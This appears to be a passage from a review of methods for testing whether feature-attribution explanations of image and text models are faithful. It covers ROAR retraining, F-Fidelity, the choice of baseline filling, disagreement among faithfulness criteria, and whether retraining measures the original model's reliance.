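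In the last-layer test on ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels replaced, Integrated Gradients gave 24.7% on a ResNet-50 network, against 13.0% for random choice. On a Swin transformer, a newer type of network, it gave only 9.9%, against 8.0% for random choice. A version that averages over noisy copies of the image did well on both networks, with 35.6% on the ResNet-50 and 42.9% on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients fails on the transformer because it follows a straight path from the blank image to the real one.

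*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the network once, on images with random pixels missing. Because the choice of missing pixels doesn't depend on the label or the explanation, the network can't learn to infer the label from their pattern. The test then deletes only a random part of the top-scoring pixels, and never a larger share than was missing during fine-tuning.

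They tested the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so that the correct order of quality was known. For Grad-CAM explanations on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of −0.99 with the correct ranking. F-Fidelity's correlation was 0.60. On a second image dataset, the correlations were 1.00 for F-Fidelity and −0.63 for ROAR. When the tests kept the top pixels instead, both methods ranked the versions correctly on both datasets. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping pixels, at least for images. On sensor data from boilers, the same kind of test gave a correlation of only 0.36 for retraining and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

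For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes examples with missing words when fine-tuning the model that people will use. That same model is the one being explained, and it handles deleted words normally. This fine-tuning caused no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Tests without retraining remain common, and they still have the problem of what to put in place of the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet and found that the ranking of the methods depended on what replaced those pixels. They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Filling with zeros makes Integrated Gradients one of the best possible methods, while adding random noise favors plain gradients. This is another reason for caution about the results of Cai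 and colleagues, who fill with the same blank value that Integrated Gradients starts from. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data.

Recent papers handle this in different ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports ROAD scores for both orders of deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of filling because the results depend on which is used. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which studies very large images, warns that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a test as valid only if the model was trained on such deletions.

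Criteria for evaluating explanations can disagree even if removed features are filled in perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting them changes it. Suppose a model rates a review as positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and a review contains both. An explanation that selects only "great" fully meets the first criterion and completely fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which criterion to use.

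### Whose reliance does retraining measure?

Better masks and fillings can't remove the objection that the retrained network is a different network. For the earlier near-duplicate models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, the correct explanation marks $x_1$ in the first and $x_2$ in the second. But retraining on either feature alone gives the same error, so neither ROAR nor its opposite can distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. As with leave-one-covariate-out, the result describes what a newly trained model can do.

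Hooker's team acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model. Their own demonstration shows that a model can also rely on inputs whose deletion causes no loss of accuracy after retraining. They made a table of 16 columns, only four of which were related to the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Deleting those 12 quickly damaged a fitted linear model, while a retrained model lost nothing. They took this as proof that retraining exposes a bad ranking. But all 16 columns shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12.

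Retraining can therefore test whether the selected inputs carry information about the label, provided that the selection itself doesn't reveal the label. Training a network on the masks alone directly checks whether the selection reveals it. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as an indicator of a dataset's key features. To find out whether the original network used those inputs, a test should leave its weights unchanged, and the network should preferably have been trained from the start to handle missing inputs. Another option is to train a network to respond to an artificial pattern and check whether the explanation identifies it, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) does.
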